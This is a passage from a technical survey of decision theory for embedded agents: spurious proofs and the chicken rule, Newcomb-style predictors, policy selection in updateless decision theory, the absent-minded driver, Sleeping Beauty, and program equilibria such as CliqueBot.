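2. The agent finds it, compares 5 with 0, and returns 5.
3. So world() returns 5, and the first half of P is true.
4. The agent does not return 10, so the second half is true as well.
5. So P is true.

This proves □P → P, so by Löb's theorem, S proves P without any assumptions. The agent finds the proof and takes $5, although it could have taken $10.

*Embedded Agency* calls this a *spurious proof*. The proof is valid and P is true, but the second half of P is true only because the agent does not take $10. The agent goes wrong when it treats "agent() == 10 implies world() == 0" as information about what it would get by taking $10.

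### Which searches are vulnerable

Benson-Tilsen (2014), in *UDT with Known Search Order*, points out that an argument like this works only if the proof exists and S can prove that the agent will find it before a genuine one. This requires S to prove a good deal about the order of the agent's search. If the argument worked for any search order, the agent could use the same argument to prove that it takes $10, and S would be inconsistent.

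The agent in *What a reduction of “could” could look like* checks every proof up to a length limit, then picks the theorem with the highest payoff. It takes $10 here if the limit is high enough, because the proof that returning 10 yields 10 is a few lines long and no theorem about returning 5 can have a payoff above 5 if S is consistent. If the limit is too low for that proof but high enough for a spurious one, the agent may take $5.

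Benson-Tilsen works out exactly how another kind of agent behaves, one with an oracle that reports whether a given statement is provable in PA. For each act, the agent goes through the possible payoffs in a fixed order and records the first one for which there is a proof. It then takes the act with the highest recorded payoff. The world is simple enough that the true payoff of each act is provable.

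For each act, the recorded payoff is either the true one or the first one on the list. If PA proves a false payoff for an act, then since it also proves the true one, it proves that the agent doesn't take that act. It therefore proves every payoff for the act, including the first on the list, so the agent records that one.

Ignoring ties, his theorem implies that this agent takes the $5 exactly when the first payoff it checks for the $10 option is lower than both $5 and the first payoff it checks for the $5 option. For example, it takes the $5 if it first checks a payoff of $0 for the $10 option and a payoff of $5 for the $5 option. If it first checks a payoff of $10 for the $10 option, it takes the $10.

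An agent can also go wrong when something else searches for the proof. Benja Fallenstein was the first to point out that spurious proofs are a problem for UDT, and in 2012 Slepnev gave a concrete example in *An example of self-fulfilling spurious proofs in UDT*. His agent A receives a proof as input. If the proof is valid and shows that some action is best, A takes that action. Otherwise, A works out what to do by itself. Action 1 yields 5, and any other action yields 10.

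A proof about what A does when given that same proof would have to contain itself. Slepnev avoids this by writing a program Q that generates the proof, and having the proof refer to A(Q()). Write U for the world program, and let X be the statement that U() returns 5 if A(Q()) returns 1, and at most 5 if A(Q()) returns anything else. Q searches for a proof of X and returns it. Quining lets the definitions of X and Q refer to each other. If X has a proof, Q finds it and A returns 1. U then returns 5, so both halves of X are true. S can prove that X is true if it has a proof, so by Löb's theorem X is provable, and A takes the worse act.

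A checks the proof properly, and the proof is valid, so checking for validity doesn't protect it. Valid proofs can lead such an agent to take any act. Slepnev built his searcher to mislead the agent, but a searcher could also do this by accident. Suppose the world program does a long calculation before it returns 10. The genuine proof that the second act is better has to include that calculation, while the spurious proof can leave it out and may be much shorter. A searcher that starts with the acts likely to have short proofs might then find the spurious one first. If the long calculation led to 0 instead of 10, the agent might take the right act because of a spurious proof.

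### Adding a little randomness

*Embedded Agency* argues that making an agent uncertain about its own action often doesn't stop it from proving absurd things about the actions it doesn't take. For example, an agent that is 95% sure it faces the $5 and $10 problem can still find a spurious proof about what happens if it does.

A commenter on *A model of UDT with a halting oracle* suggested that the agent reason as if each run had a small chance of acting at random. It could then work out what usually happens when it takes a given action. Slepnev replied that this works only if the random choices of all the agent's copies are correlated.

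In Newcomb's problem, if the same random event affects both the agent and the predictor's simulation of it, the simulation still matches the agent. But then someone has to tell the agent which parts of the world are copies of it, which proof search was meant to discover. If independent random events affect the agent and the simulation, a random change in the agent's action probably won't change the prediction. Taking both boxes then seems to yield $1,000 more, so the agent takes both, as causal decision theory (CDT) recommends.

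### Playing chicken

The best-known guard against spurious proofs is a rule that Vladimir Nesov stated in 2011 as "To avoid confusion, immediately perform any action that implies absurdity." It is now called *playing chicken with the universe*, after the game in which two drivers race towards each other and the first to swerve loses. In *A model of UDT with a halting oracle*, the agent can ask an oracle whether S proves a given statement, and does the following:

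1. If S proves "agent() != a" for some act a, it returns a.
2. Otherwise, it finds a payoff u for each act a such that S proves "agent() == a implies world() == u". If there is none for some act, it gives up.
3. It returns the act with the highest payoff found.

Suppose S proved that taking $10 yields nothing. S also proves, directly from the code of world(), that taking $10 yields $10. Together, these imply that the agent doesn't take $10, so S proves "agent() != 10". By step 1, the agent then takes $10, and S has proved something false. So if S proves only truths, the spurious proof doesn't exist. Step 1 never triggers, and the agent reaches step 3 and takes $10. S cannot prove that this reasoning is correct, because it can't prove that it proves only truths.

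The same argument works in Newcomb's problem and in the Prisoner's Dilemma between two copies. It also defines "the best act" in a deterministic world as the act that S proves to be best, if there is one. Slepnev admits that an act may have no provable payoff, and says this often happens in games where the players' positions differ.

No real agent has such an oracle. *A model of UDT without proof limits* describes an agent that doesn't need one. The agent searches through proofs until it has found at least one payoff for each act, and notes the length L of the longest proof it used. Before acting, it checks all proofs shorter than 10^L. If it finds a proof that it won't take some act, it takes that act.

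If this agent found a spurious proof about the $10 option, L would be at least about the length of the world program's code, because the proof must refer to that program. The genuine proof would then be far shorter than 10^L, so the agent would find a proof that it doesn't take the $10, and would then take the $10. As before, this can't happen if S proves only truths. The guard fails if the genuine proof is exponentially longer than the spurious one, which might happen if the world program does a very long calculation.

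Benson-Tilsen shows that the agent he studies can get the same protection by checking every act for the highest possible payoff before checking for any lower one. If PA proved that the agent doesn't take some act, it would also prove that this act yields the highest payoff, and the agent would take an act with such a proof. He proves that no other search order guarantees the best result whatever the true payoffs are. Soares and Fallenstein's algorithm goes through the outcomes from best to worst, so it has this protection too.

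### Objections to the chicken rule

Benson-Tilsen dislikes the rule even so, because an agent that follows it deliberately prevents itself from knowing what it will do. It is also unclear whether the agent would keep the rule if it could rewrite its own code. The rule is hard to extend to agents that reason with probabilities. The obvious counterpart is to take any act with probability zero, but in one framework this may raise the act's probability only to an infinitesimal.

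*Two Issues with Playing Chicken with the Universe* describes an agent that pictures a number only when it is about to choose it. Someone with access to its brain scans could show that it will take $5. If the agent had this evidence and followed the chicken rule, it would have to take $10, but then it would not have chosen the number it pictured. So the agent either can't have the evidence or can't follow the rule. The same is true of a program whose state already reveals its choice.

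The rule also doesn't guarantee that the one payoff S proves for an act is the payoff the act would really bring. *A Counterexample to an Informal Conjecture on Proof Length and Logical Counterfactuals* describes a world that pays 5 if the agent returns 2. If the agent returns 1, the world pays 10 if PA is consistent and 0 otherwise. The agent returns 1 if PA proves that doing so yields 10, and otherwise returns 2.

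Suppose this agent returns 1. Then PA proves that returning 1 yields 10. PA can also prove that the agent returns 1, because it can verify the proof that led the agent to do so. So PA proves that the world returns 10, and hence that PA is consistent. By Gödel's theorem, PA is then inconsistent, and the agent gets 0. This reasoning can be carried out in PA, so PA proves that returning 1 yields 0. The agent therefore returns 2 and gets 5. But PA is consistent, as nearly every mathematician believes, so a program that simply returns 1 would get 10.

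*A Counterexample to an Informal Conjecture on Proof Length and Logical Counterfactuals* uses this case against Scott Garrabrant's conjecture about how to recognise what would really follow from an act. The idea was to trust a proof that an act has some result if any proof of a different result is much longer or doesn't exist. Here PA has a short proof that returning 1 yields 0 and no proof that it yields 10. The post also gives a version with a limited proof search, in which PA proves both, but the proof that it yields 10 is much longer.

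An agent that plays chicken also gets only 5 in this world. Using Löb's theorem, PA can show that such an agent would return 1 only if PA had proved that it wouldn't. PA would then be inconsistent, and returning 1 would yield 0. The example shows that even when S proves exactly one payoff for each act, that payoff may be correct only in a world where S is inconsistent. It is a contrived example, because few decisions depend on whether arithmetic is consistent.

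### When the agent can outcompute its predictor

An agent can also do badly because it proves too much about its predictor. Suppose the predictor in Newcomb's problem has limited computing power but can still reason about the agent's code, while the agent is powerful enough to work out what the predictor will do. Once the agent knows what is in box 2, it can prove that taking both boxes yields $1,000 more, so it takes both. The predictor can foresee this without running the agent, so it leaves box 2 empty, and the agent gets only $1,000. Slepnev described this problem, called *agent simulates predictor*, in 2011.

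*Agents that can predict their Newcomb predictor* gives a formal version with two proof systems, PA and ZFC. ZFC, the standard axioms of set theory, can prove that everything PA proves is true. The predictor checks ZFC proofs up to some length and fills box 2 if it finds a proof that the agent takes one box. The agent can search all PA proofs, however long. For each payoff from $1,001,000 down to $0, it checks whether PA proves that some act yields that payoff, and it takes the first such act it finds.

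The predictor's search is finite, so PA can prove the search's result by tracing it step by step. If the predictor fills box 2, PA proves that taking both boxes yields $1,001,000, and the agent takes both. If the predictor leaves box 2 empty, PA proves that taking both yields $1,000 and that taking one yields nothing, and the agent again takes both. ZFC has a short proof that the agent takes both boxes in either case, so the predictor finds such a proof and leaves box 2 empty.

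If we swap the two search methods, the agent gets $1,000,000. Now the agent checks ZFC proofs up to some length, and the predictor can search all PA proofs. The agent can't trace the predictor's search, but it has a short proof that PA is reliable and that PA proofs can trace the agent's run. The agent can therefore prove that the predictor fills box 2 exactly when the agent takes one box, so it takes one box. *Agent Simulates Predictor using Second-Level Oracles* reproduces the problem for agents and predictors with more powerful oracles.

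Greater predictive power can also be a disadvantage in games. In *Agent-Simulates-Predictor Variant of the Prisoner’s Dilemma*, a human and a UDT agent each write down a whole number from 0 to 10, and each receives the number they wrote if the two add up to at most 10. The human can't predict the agent but knows that the agent can predict humans. So the human writes 9, and the agent, foreseeing this, writes 1.

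It is debatable whether taking both boxes is a mistake here. A commenter on *Agents that can predict their Newcomb predictor* notes that the agent's system, PA, can't prove that the predictor's system is consistent. If the agent has no reason to trust the predictor, one could argue that it should take both boxes. The commenter still worries that PA proves that taking one box yields nothing, and not that it yields $1,000,000. An EDT agent that had learned the prediction would also take both boxes, so one can accept the matching premise and still think this agent chooses correctly.

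### Proving the equivalence before the prediction

The 2012 proposal that split an agent into a Simulator, a Correlator and an Executive suggests a way to avoid this outcome. If the predictor shares most of the agent's code, an agent that tries short proofs first should discover that its output matches the predictor's before it can work out the prediction. It could then prove that taking one box yields $1,000,000 and immediately take one box.

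This can work only if the agent stops there. Suppose it checks all proofs up to a limit high enough to include a proof that the predictor returns 1. If it also had a short proof that it returns the same value as the predictor, it could prove that it returns 1, and therefore that returning 2 yields a billion dollars. It would then return 2, so its proof system would have proved a falsehood. If the system proves only truths, then, an agent that searches far enough to learn the prediction can't also have a short proof that it matches the predictor.

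The suggestion therefore depends on when the agent stops searching. An agent that acts on the first payoffs it finds may act on a spurious proof, so it needs a guard. For example, it could check all proofs shorter than 10^L for one showing that it won't take some action. This guard may work with a predictor that runs the same search. The predictor must also complete the check, which takes more than 10^L steps, so a proof that traces the predictor's whole run is too long for the agent to find during the check. But the agent must still find the proof of equivalence early enough, and the predictor needs enough time to reach the same point.

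A predictor with quite different code, such as the one that searches ZFC proofs, doesn't run the same search as the agent. The agent would need some other reason to believe that the prediction matches its choice, and PA can't prove in general that what ZFC proves is true.

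## Copies that receive different information

Two runs of the same deterministic program can return different outputs if they receive different inputs. For example, a program that returns its own input returns 1 when given 1 and 2 when given 2. Identical code guarantees only that both runs follow the same *policy*, a complete mapping from possible inputs to outputs. An agent that wants to use this link between runs therefore has to reason about policies.

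### Two copies that must choose differently

In 2010, Wei Dai described a problem that his updateless decision theory (UDT) failed to solve. Someone copies an agent, gives one copy the number 1 and the other the number 2, and asks each to choose A or B without communicating. Each copy gets $10 if they choose differently and nothing if they choose the same.

```python
def world():
    if agent(1) != agent(2):
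        return 10
    return 0
```

Both copies want world() to return 10, so they have no conflict of interest. Under the first form of UDT, the copy that receives 1 compares the consequences of returning A and returning B on that input. To do this, it needs to know what agent(2) returns in each case, and neither of the obvious assumptions helps:

- If it assumes that agent(2) returns the same as agent(1), both A and B lead to a payoff of 0. It sees no way to get $10.
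- If it assumes that agent(2) returns the opposite, both A and B lead to a payoff of 10. It is indifferent, so it might as well return A. But the copy that receives 2 goes through the same reasoning and also returns A, so they get nothing, and the assumption was false.

As *Updateless Decision Theory* recounts, this failure led Dai to revise the theory. In the revised form, UDT1.1, the agent puts its input aside, works out what would follow from each policy it could have, and picks the best one. Only then does it look up its own input in that policy. Here there are four policies:

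| Output on input 1 | Output on input 2 | Each copy gets |
|---|---|---|
| A | A | $0 |
| B | B | $0 |
| A | B | $10 |
| B | A | $10 |

The last two policies are equally good, so the agent needs a tie-breaking rule, such as taking whichever comes first in the table. Both copies have the same code, so they use the same rule and pick the same policy. The copy with number 1 returns A, and the copy with number 2 returns B.

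This works because two copies that ignore their inputs while choosing a policy are doing the same calculation. The matching premise then applies to their choice of policy, even though their outputs differ. The tie-breaking rule must not depend on the input, or the copies could choose different policies.

A commenter argued that the first form of UDT could also solve the problem, given the right mathematical intuition subroutine. Suppose copy 1 is certain that copy 2 will return B whatever copy 1 does, and copy 2 is certain that copy 1 will return A. Copy 1 then does best by returning A and copy 2 by returning B, so both beliefs are true. Someone else called this cheating, because whoever wrote the subroutine had already chosen the policy. The commenter replied that the example was meant only to show that such an agent exists. It does show that, but a decision theory is supposed to help find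 the policy, and if each copy had been just as certain that the other would return B, both would have returned A.

### Two button games

In Dai's problem, the copies receive different inputs and have two equally good ways to coordinate. Slepnev separates these two difficulties in *UDT as a Nash Equilibrium* with a pair of games in which Alice and Bob sit in separate rooms, each with buttons numbered 1 and 2.

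Alice and Bob play a *matching game* in which each presses button 1 or button 2. Each wins $100 if both press button 1, $200 if both press button 2, and nothing if they press different buttons. Both pressing button 1 and both pressing button 2 are *Nash equilibria*, meaning that neither player can gain by changing only their own choice. If Alice and Bob are copies with the same input, the first form of UDT is enough. The agent proves that it wins $200 if every run with this input presses button 2, so it presses button 2.

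In the *instruction game*, the experimenter tells each of two players which button to press, and their instructions may differ. Each player wins $500 if both obey, $100 if only one obeys, and nothing if neither does. The only equilibrium is for both to obey, but Slepnev's proof-based version of the first form can't find it. An agent told to press button 1 looks for a proof that it wins a certain amount if every run with that instruction obeys. There is no easy proof of this, because the payoff also depends on a run that may have received the other instruction. An agent that chooses a policy instead can prove that "press whichever button you are told to" wins $500.

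Slepnev concludes that choosing a policy makes more equilibria reachable but isn't a method for selecting among them. He adds that tie-breaking is a technicality that every decision theory needs. If we change Dai's problem so that both copies prefer the outcome in which number 1 returns A and number 2 returns B, the first form still fails even though there is no tie.

Another participant in the discussion saw less of a difference, because the best policy is also an equilibrium, so picking it does select one. This participant also thought it obvious that a copy should obey in the instruction game, unless it believes that obeying makes the other copy less likely to obey. Slepnev answered that the distinction may blur for agents that reason with probabilities, and that we can't tell until someone formalises mathematical intuition.

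An agent that follows causal decision theory (CDT) solves the instruction game. Obeying wins it an extra $400 if the other player obeys and an extra $100 otherwise, so it obeys whatever it expects the other player to do. But it can fail in the matching game, where it presses button 1 if it thinks the chance of the other player pressing button 2 is below one third. A proof-based agent could also solve the instruction game if it accepted comparisons that hold the other player's action fixed. But the same kind of comparison led it to take both boxes in Newcomb's problem when it couldn't prove that the predictor was equivalent to itself.

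Slepnev also claims that if the players of a game all want the same outcomes, it is a Nash equilibrium for each of them to follow UDT, and that no other way of playing would give them a higher expected utility. A player could then follow the simplest best equilibrium without proving anything about the others' code. A commenter objected that this may be a bad idea if the others are doing something else. Slepnev agreed that a player is at most justified in assuming that the others use UDT, and said he kept changing his mind about the idea. The idea doesn't cover the Prisoner's Dilemma, where the players want different outcomes.

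### The absent-minded driver

Two runs can also occur one after the other, with no memory passing between them. *On the Interpretation of Decision Problems with Imperfect Recall* (Piccione and Rubinstein, 1997) introduced the best-known example. A driver has to take the second exit from a highway to get home, which is worth 4 to him. The first exit leads into a disastrous area and is worth 0. If he passes both exits, he spends the night at a motel, which is worth 1. The exits look the same, and when he reaches one, he can't remember whether he has already passed another.

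*Absent-Minded Driver dilemma* points out that this resembles Newcomb's problem without a predictor, since only the driver's poor memory links the two choices. The driver could also be an organisation whose members act at different times on the same instructions, an interpretation Piccione and Rubinstein trace to a 1957 paper by Isbell. Or he could be a program that someone runs once at each exit.

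If the program always returns the same action, it can get only 0 or 1. It does better by choosing at random. Let agent() return the probability of continuing, and suppose that a separate random draw at each exit decides what happens. The world program can then return the expected payoff:

```python
def world():
    p1 = agent()   # chance of passing the first exit
    p2 = agent()   # chance of passing the second exit
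    return p1 * (1 - p2) * 4 + p1 * p2 * 1
```

Both calls return the same number p, so the value is

4p(1 − p) + p² = 4p − 3p².

The expected payoff is highest when 4 − 6p = 0, so the best plan is to continue with probability 2/3 at each exit. Its expected payoff is 8/3 − 4/3 = 4/3, compared with 1.25 for tossing a fair coin at each exit.

The difficulty comes when the driver reaches an exit and reconsiders his plan. Suppose he has ruled out random choices and plans to continue. He thinks there is a 1/2 chance that he is at the second exit, so exiting seems to be worth 2, while his plan is worth only 1. He now wants to change his plan, even though his preferences are the same and he has learned nothing new, since he knew that he would reach an exit. If he then reflects that he would also have exited earlier, he concludes that he must be at the first exit, where it is best to continue.

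Now suppose that he plans to continue with probability 2/3. Out of 300 such trips, he would reach the first exit 300 times and the second about 200 times, so he gives probability 3/5 to being at the first. Suppose also that he thinks that what he does now won't change what he does at any other exit. His options are then worth:

- Exit: 3/5 × 0 + 2/5 × 4 = 1.6.
- Continue: if he is at the first exit, he will go on to get 1/3 × 4 + 2/3 × 1 = 2, and if he is at the second, he gets 1. So this is worth 3/5 × 2 + 2/5 × 1 = 1.6.

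He is indifferent between exiting and continuing, and has no reason to abandon his plan. (Both are worth 1.6, and not 4/3, because he is averaging over visits to exits. Trips that reach the second exit count twice in this average, and they never end with a payoff of 0.)

Piccione and Rubinstein also consider a driver who believes he will use the rule he adopts now at both exits. If this driver gives probability 3/5 to being at the first exit, he wants to continue with probability 1/3 rather than 2/3. The only plan he wouldn't want to change is to continue with probability 4/9, which has an expected payoff of only 32/27, or about 1.19. He goes wrong because his beliefs give extra weight to trips that reach both exits, and he also treats his choice as settling what happens at both.

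He could instead count each trip only once and divide its probability among the exits he reaches on it. Piccione and Rubinstein find this way of forming beliefs reasonable too. There are then four combinations, and this table gives the probability of continuing with which each kind of driver would be content:

| What the driver thinks his choice affects | Counting every visit | Counting every trip once |
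|---|---|---|
| Only this exit, as under CDT | 2/3 | about 0.74 |
| Every exit he reaches, as under EDT | 4/9 | 2/3 |

So CDT and evidential decision theory (EDT) can both lead to the best plan, but they require different beliefs about where the driver is. An EDT driver who counts each trip once makes the same calculation he made at the bar.

The wrong combination can also cost money. Suppose a fair coin decides whether someone visits a place once (heads) or twice (tails), and he doesn't remember any earlier visit. At each visit, he can accept a bet that pays him $1.10 if the coin landed heads and costs him $1 if it landed tails. If he counts trips, he thinks heads and tails are equally likely, so under CDT he accepts. But if the coin landed tails, he accepts twice and loses $2, so on average he loses 45 cents. Under EDT, he declines because he takes into account that accepting once means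 accepting every time.

Aumann, Hart and Perry argue in *The Absent-Minded Driver* that there is no paradox, because the considerations at the bar and at the exit differ but do not conflict. Piccione and Rubinstein proved that an agent never has reason to abandon the best plan on reconsideration if it counts visits and holds its other choices fixed. They were less sure that an agent should reason this way. They saw some appeal both in treating the agent's other choices as fixed and in assuming it will repeat whatever it does now, but thought neither assumption was always valid.

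### CDT for an agent that doesn't know which run it is

The driver at the exit knows everything about his situation except his own position. An agent in Newcomb's problem may face the same uncertainty if the predictor forecasts its choice by running the agent. If both runs receive the same input, the agent can't tell whether it is the one that will get the money or the one in the predictor's simulation.

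Let s be the probability that it is the simulation. If it is, taking one box causes the predictor to put $1,000,000 in box 2. If it isn't, taking one box costs it the $1,000 in box 1. So taking one box is better under CDT if

s × 1,000,000 > (1 − s) × 1,000,

which holds whenever s is greater than 1/1001. With one simulated run and one real one, s is 1/2, and taking one box is better by $499,500 on average. The agent uses only ordinary causal effects here and does not need the matching premise.

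This calculation, like the one for the Prisoner's Dilemma, assumes that the agent cares about a payoff that may belong to the other run. An agent that wants money only for itself takes both boxes. The calculation also assumes that the predictor simulates the agent. If the predictor instead proves what the agent will do without running it, the agent has to decide whether finding such a proof counts as running it.

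The result can fail when the simulated and real runs receive different inputs. Suppose the simulated run receives "test" and the real run receives "real". The best policy, which CDT also recommends, is to take one box on "test" and both boxes on "real", which yields $1,001,000. Running identical code doesn't help the predictor here, because it only learns what the agent does on "test". To learn from a simulation how a program will really behave, a predictor must therefore give it an input that the program can't tell from the real one.

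An agent may also choose by policy when it knows that it is in an unlucky situation. In Vladimir Nesov's *counterfactual mugging*, a reliable predictor tosses a fair coin. If it lands tails, the predictor asks the agent for $100. If it lands heads, the predictor pays the agent $10,000, but only if the agent would have paid after tails. Before the toss, the expected value of a policy of paying is half of $10,000 minus half of $100, or $4,950, and the expected value of refusing is zero. An agent that follows UDT therefore pays, even after seeing the coin land tails.

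A CDT agent may also pay if the predictor simulates it to find out what it would do. An agent asked for $100 might be the simulation that the predictor runs after heads. If it thinks there is a 50% chance of this, and cares about what the real agent receives, the expected value of paying is again $4,950. If it is certain that it is the real agent, it refuses. UDT recommends paying in both cases, and someone who rejects FDT's advice in the Bomb case may find this equally hard to accept.

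### Why the best policy survives reconsideration

Jessica Taylor proved that this kind of agreement holds generally. In her model, the agent receives an observation at each step, remembers nothing from earlier steps, and chooses an action using a policy that may be random. The model covers the absent-minded driver, and also Newcomb's problem and counterfactual mugging if the predictor simulates the agent.

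Suppose the agent follows some policy and is unsure where it is. It weights each possible state of the world by how often it expects to be in that state under the policy, just as the driver counts visits. It then evaluates each action by CDT, assuming it follows the policy at all other steps. Taylor calls a policy *locally optimal* if every action it ever uses is best by this calculation. She proved that every policy with the highest expected utility at the outset is locally optimal.

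The driver's world program shows why. When both calls return 2/3, raising p1 alone by a tiny amount d raises the value by (4 − 3 × 2/3)d = 2d, and raising p2 alone by d lowers it by 3 × 2/3 × d = 2d. A new policy changes both calls, and the effects of tiny changes add up, so their total here is zero. A CDT agent considers one call at a time, but it weights each call by how often it occurs, so it adds up the same effects. If some action looked better in this sum than one the policy uses, shifting a little probability towards it would improve the policy, so the policy would not be the best.

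A locally optimal policy is not always optimal, so an agent can be stuck with a poor one. In the matching game, pressing button 1 is locally optimal because each run expects the other to press it too. In Dai's problem, choosing at random with equal odds on both inputs is locally optimal but worth only $5.

Tewolde, Oesterheld and colleagues (2023), in *The Computational Complexity of Single-Player Imperfect-Recall Games*, report a more detailed result by Oesterheld and Conitzer. They call a policy an *equilibrium* if the agent never wants to depart from it in any situation that it can recognise. Every policy that is best at the outset is an equilibrium for an EDT agent that counts trips once. Every equilibrium of that kind is also one for a CDT agent that counts visits. One of their examples shows that neither statement holds in reverse. The agent has to choose L, C or R in one kind of situation,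 which can occur twice, and X or Y in another. Its expected payoff is

5 × P(L) × P(R) × P(X) + P(R) × P(Y).

- *Always C, then X* is worth 0. A CDT agent is content with it, because the payoff of 5 requires both L and R, and changing a single choice can't provide both. An EDT agent would switch to L and R with equal odds.
- *Always R, then Y* is worth 1. An EDT agent is content with it, because it can't gain by changing its behaviour in only one of the two kinds of situation.
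- *L or R with equal odds, then X* is worth 5/4, the most that any policy can achieve.

The agent must change its action on two inputs at once to get from the policy worth 1 to the one worth 5/4. The first form of UDT can fail for the same reason, and choosing whole policies avoids that failure.

### How hard it is to find the best policy

UDT1.1 goes through every policy, and the number of policies grows very quickly with the number of possible inputs. An agent with two possible outputs and 20 possible inputs has more than a million policies, even without counting those that make random choices. An agent that never forgets anything can find its best policy efficiently. For an agent that does forget, Tewolde and colleagues show that even deciding whether some policy reaches a given payoff is *NP-hard*, which means that no known efficient method always works and most experts doubt that one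 exists. This holds even if the agent can recognise only one kind of situation and makes at most three choices in a row.

Finding a policy that satisfies a CDT agent is probably easier. The expected payoff is a polynomial in the probabilities that make up the policy, like 4p − 3p² for the driver. Tewolde and colleagues prove that the CDT equilibria are exactly the policies that satisfy the first-order conditions for a maximum of this polynomial. An agent can therefore look for an equilibrium by starting from any policy and repeatedly making small improvements. This can still take very long in the worst case, and finding the best equilibrium is again NP-hard.

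The same paper gives reasons to study forgetful agents even though computers have plenty of memory. People may run one program in many places that can't share information, or require it to delete private data. They may also test the program in a simulation before trusting it in the real world, where it won't remember the test.

*Imperfect-Recall Games* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) extends the complexity analysis to games with several forgetful players. Such games may have no Nash equilibrium if each player must randomize separately at each choice. But *On Equilibria in Games with Imperfect Recall* (Lambert, Marple and Shoham, 2018) proves that every finite game has an equilibrium if each player reconsiders one choice at a time, as the driver does.

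Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Decision Making under Imperfect Recall*, compared search methods on 61 problems, including some about testing agents in simulation. Regret matching, a family of methods long used for two-player games such as poker, consistently beat standard methods that climb the slope of the payoff function, often by orders of magnitude. These methods look for policies that satisfy the first-order conditions, so even a faster search may not find the best policy overall.

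### Deciding without a probability of being a particular copy

Under CDT, an agent must assign a probability to being each of its runs, and philosophers disagree about how. The standard example is the Sleeping Beauty problem. Beauty goes to sleep on Sunday and wakes on Monday. If a fair coin lands heads, she never wakes again. If it lands tails, a drug makes her forget Monday, and she wakes again on Tuesday. *Thirders* think that when she wakes, she should give heads a probability of 1/3, since over many repetitions a third of awakenings would follow heads. *Halfers* think she should keep it at 1/2.

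Armstrong (2017), in *Anthropic decision theory for self-locating beliefs*, sets this question aside and asks only what Beauty should do. Suppose that at each awakening, she can pay £x for a coupon that pays £1 if the coin landed tails. After tails she buys two coupons, and after heads only one. If she wants the largest total gain, as judged on Sunday, buying is worth

½ × 2(1 − x) + ½ × (−x) = 1 − 3x/2,

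so she should pay up to £2/3. This is what one would expect a thirder to pay. But suppose she treats her Monday and Tuesday selves as two people and cares about their average gain. Buying is then worth ½(1 − x) − ½x = ½ − x, and she should pay only up to £1/2, like a halfer. Both calculations use the same even odds for the coin and the same fact that her choices match. They differ only in what she values.

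For selfish copies, the price also depends on what "selfish" means. In one hypothetical case, the coin toss determines whether one person or two identical people are created. If a person cares only about her own body and is indifferent to cases in which only the other person exists, Armstrong's answer is £2/3. If she also cares about whichever identical person exists after heads, his answer is £1/2. Both answers rely on an extra principle about linked decisions, which he admits a causal theorist could reject.

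Armstrong then extends the approach to agents that aren't identical. He defines a *linking* as any restriction on the combinations of choices two agents could make. A linking is *self-confirming* if, when both agents believe it, their choices fit it. An agent that follows *anthropic decision theory* accepts a self-confirming linking with any agent that would do the same, then maximises its expected utility given that linking.

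Two identical agents in a Prisoner's Dilemma can accept the linking "we will choose alike", which is self-confirming because both cooperate if they both believe it. "We will choose differently" isn't self-confirming, because both agents would act on that belief in the same way. Dai's copies fail for this reason when they assume they will choose differently. The linking "number 1 returns A and number 2 returns B" would solve their problem, but so would the reverse, and Armstrong's definition doesn't say which to accept. Slepnev finds it mystifying that anthropic decision theory and FDT both went back to choosing a single output after Dai had shown how to choose a policy.

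Armstrong illustrates agents that differ with a version of Sleeping Beauty. Each copy wants money for a common cause, but has an independent 50% chance of liking the coupon's colour enough to value it at 5 pence more. The copies can't assume that they will always choose alike, but they can accept the linking that they will do so whenever the price is below £2/3 or more than 5 pence above it. For agents whose interests conflict, Armstrong says that the theory would also need an agreed way to divide the gains from cooperation, which he doesn't provide.

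## Programs that read each other's source code before acting

Two programs' choices can be linked even if the programs aren't copies, because one can read the other's code and respond to it. In a *program game*, each player submits a computer program. Each program receives the source code of the others and returns an action in an ordinary game, such as the Prisoner's Dilemma, and these actions determine what the players get. The rules can exclude programs that never halt, or treat them as having returned D (defect).

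A *program equilibrium* is a Nash equilibrium of a program game, meaning that no player could do better by submitting a different program, given what the others have submitted. Moshe Tennenholtz introduced the term in 2004.

Causal decision theory (CDT) recommends that an agent defect against a copy of itself because the agent's act has no effect on the copy's act. But when programs read each other's source code, a player's choice of program causally affects what the opponent's program does. So CDT can recommend submitting a program that cooperates.

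Reading the code doesn't guarantee cooperation, though. CooperateBot is the program that always cooperates, and DefectBot is the one that always defects. Two DefectBots form a program equilibrium, because no program can get more than 1 against DefectBot.

### Cooperating only with exact copies

The simplest program that can sustain cooperation compares the opponent's text with its own:

```python
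def clique_bot(opponent):
    if opponent == my_source:
        return "C"
    return "D"
```

The program obtains my_source by quining. *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (Oesterheld, 2022) traces the idea to Preston McAfee in 1984 and J. V. Howard in 1988. Ariel Rubinstein and Tennenholtz later used it, and many researchers now call the program CliqueBot.

Two CliqueBots cooperate, so each player gets 2. If one player submits any other program instead, the remaining CliqueBot defects because the texts differ, and the player who switched gets 1 by defecting or 0 by cooperating. Both are worse than 2, so two CliqueBots form a program equilibrium. CliqueBot is also *unexploitable*, meaning it never cooperates with a program that defects against it.

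The player could have submitted different code, which CliqueBot would then have read, so this argument needs neither the matching premise nor any impossible supposition. But it concerns the player's choice of program, not the program's choice of output. Critch (2016), in *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents*, points out that a program benefits because its opponent reads its code, and that this reading happens before the program returns anything. A program that applied CDT while running would therefore defect, even if its author wanted it to cooperate.

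Tennenholtz also proved a *folk theorem*, which is a result about which payoffs are possible in equilibrium. As Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2025) state it in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria*, a list of payoffs, one for each player, is achievable in a program equilibrium if and only if it is feasible and individually rational. *Feasible* means that the players can get these payoffs by choosing their actions independently, possibly at random. *Individually rational* means that each player gets at least their *minimax* payoff, which is the lowest payoff the others can hold a player to when that player responds as well as possible.

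The proof uses programs that compare texts, as CliqueBot does. The players' programs can do the following:

1. If every other program has the expected text, play the strategy that leads to the intended payoffs.
2. If only player j's program has a different text, play one's part in holding j to j's minimax payoff.

A player who submits any other program gets at most their minimax payoff, so nobody gains by switching. Quining lets the programs refer to each other's source code as well as their own.

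In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the minimax payoff is 1, because a player can always get at least 1 by defecting. So both players can get 2 in equilibrium, but unequal outcomes are also possible. For example, one program could always cooperate while the other cooperates only half the time, as long as each finds the expected source code when it reads the other. The first player then gets 1 on average and the second gets 2.5. The first player can't gain by switching programs, because the other program would then always defect. The folk theorem doesn't determine which of these equilibria the players will reach.

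### What an added comment does

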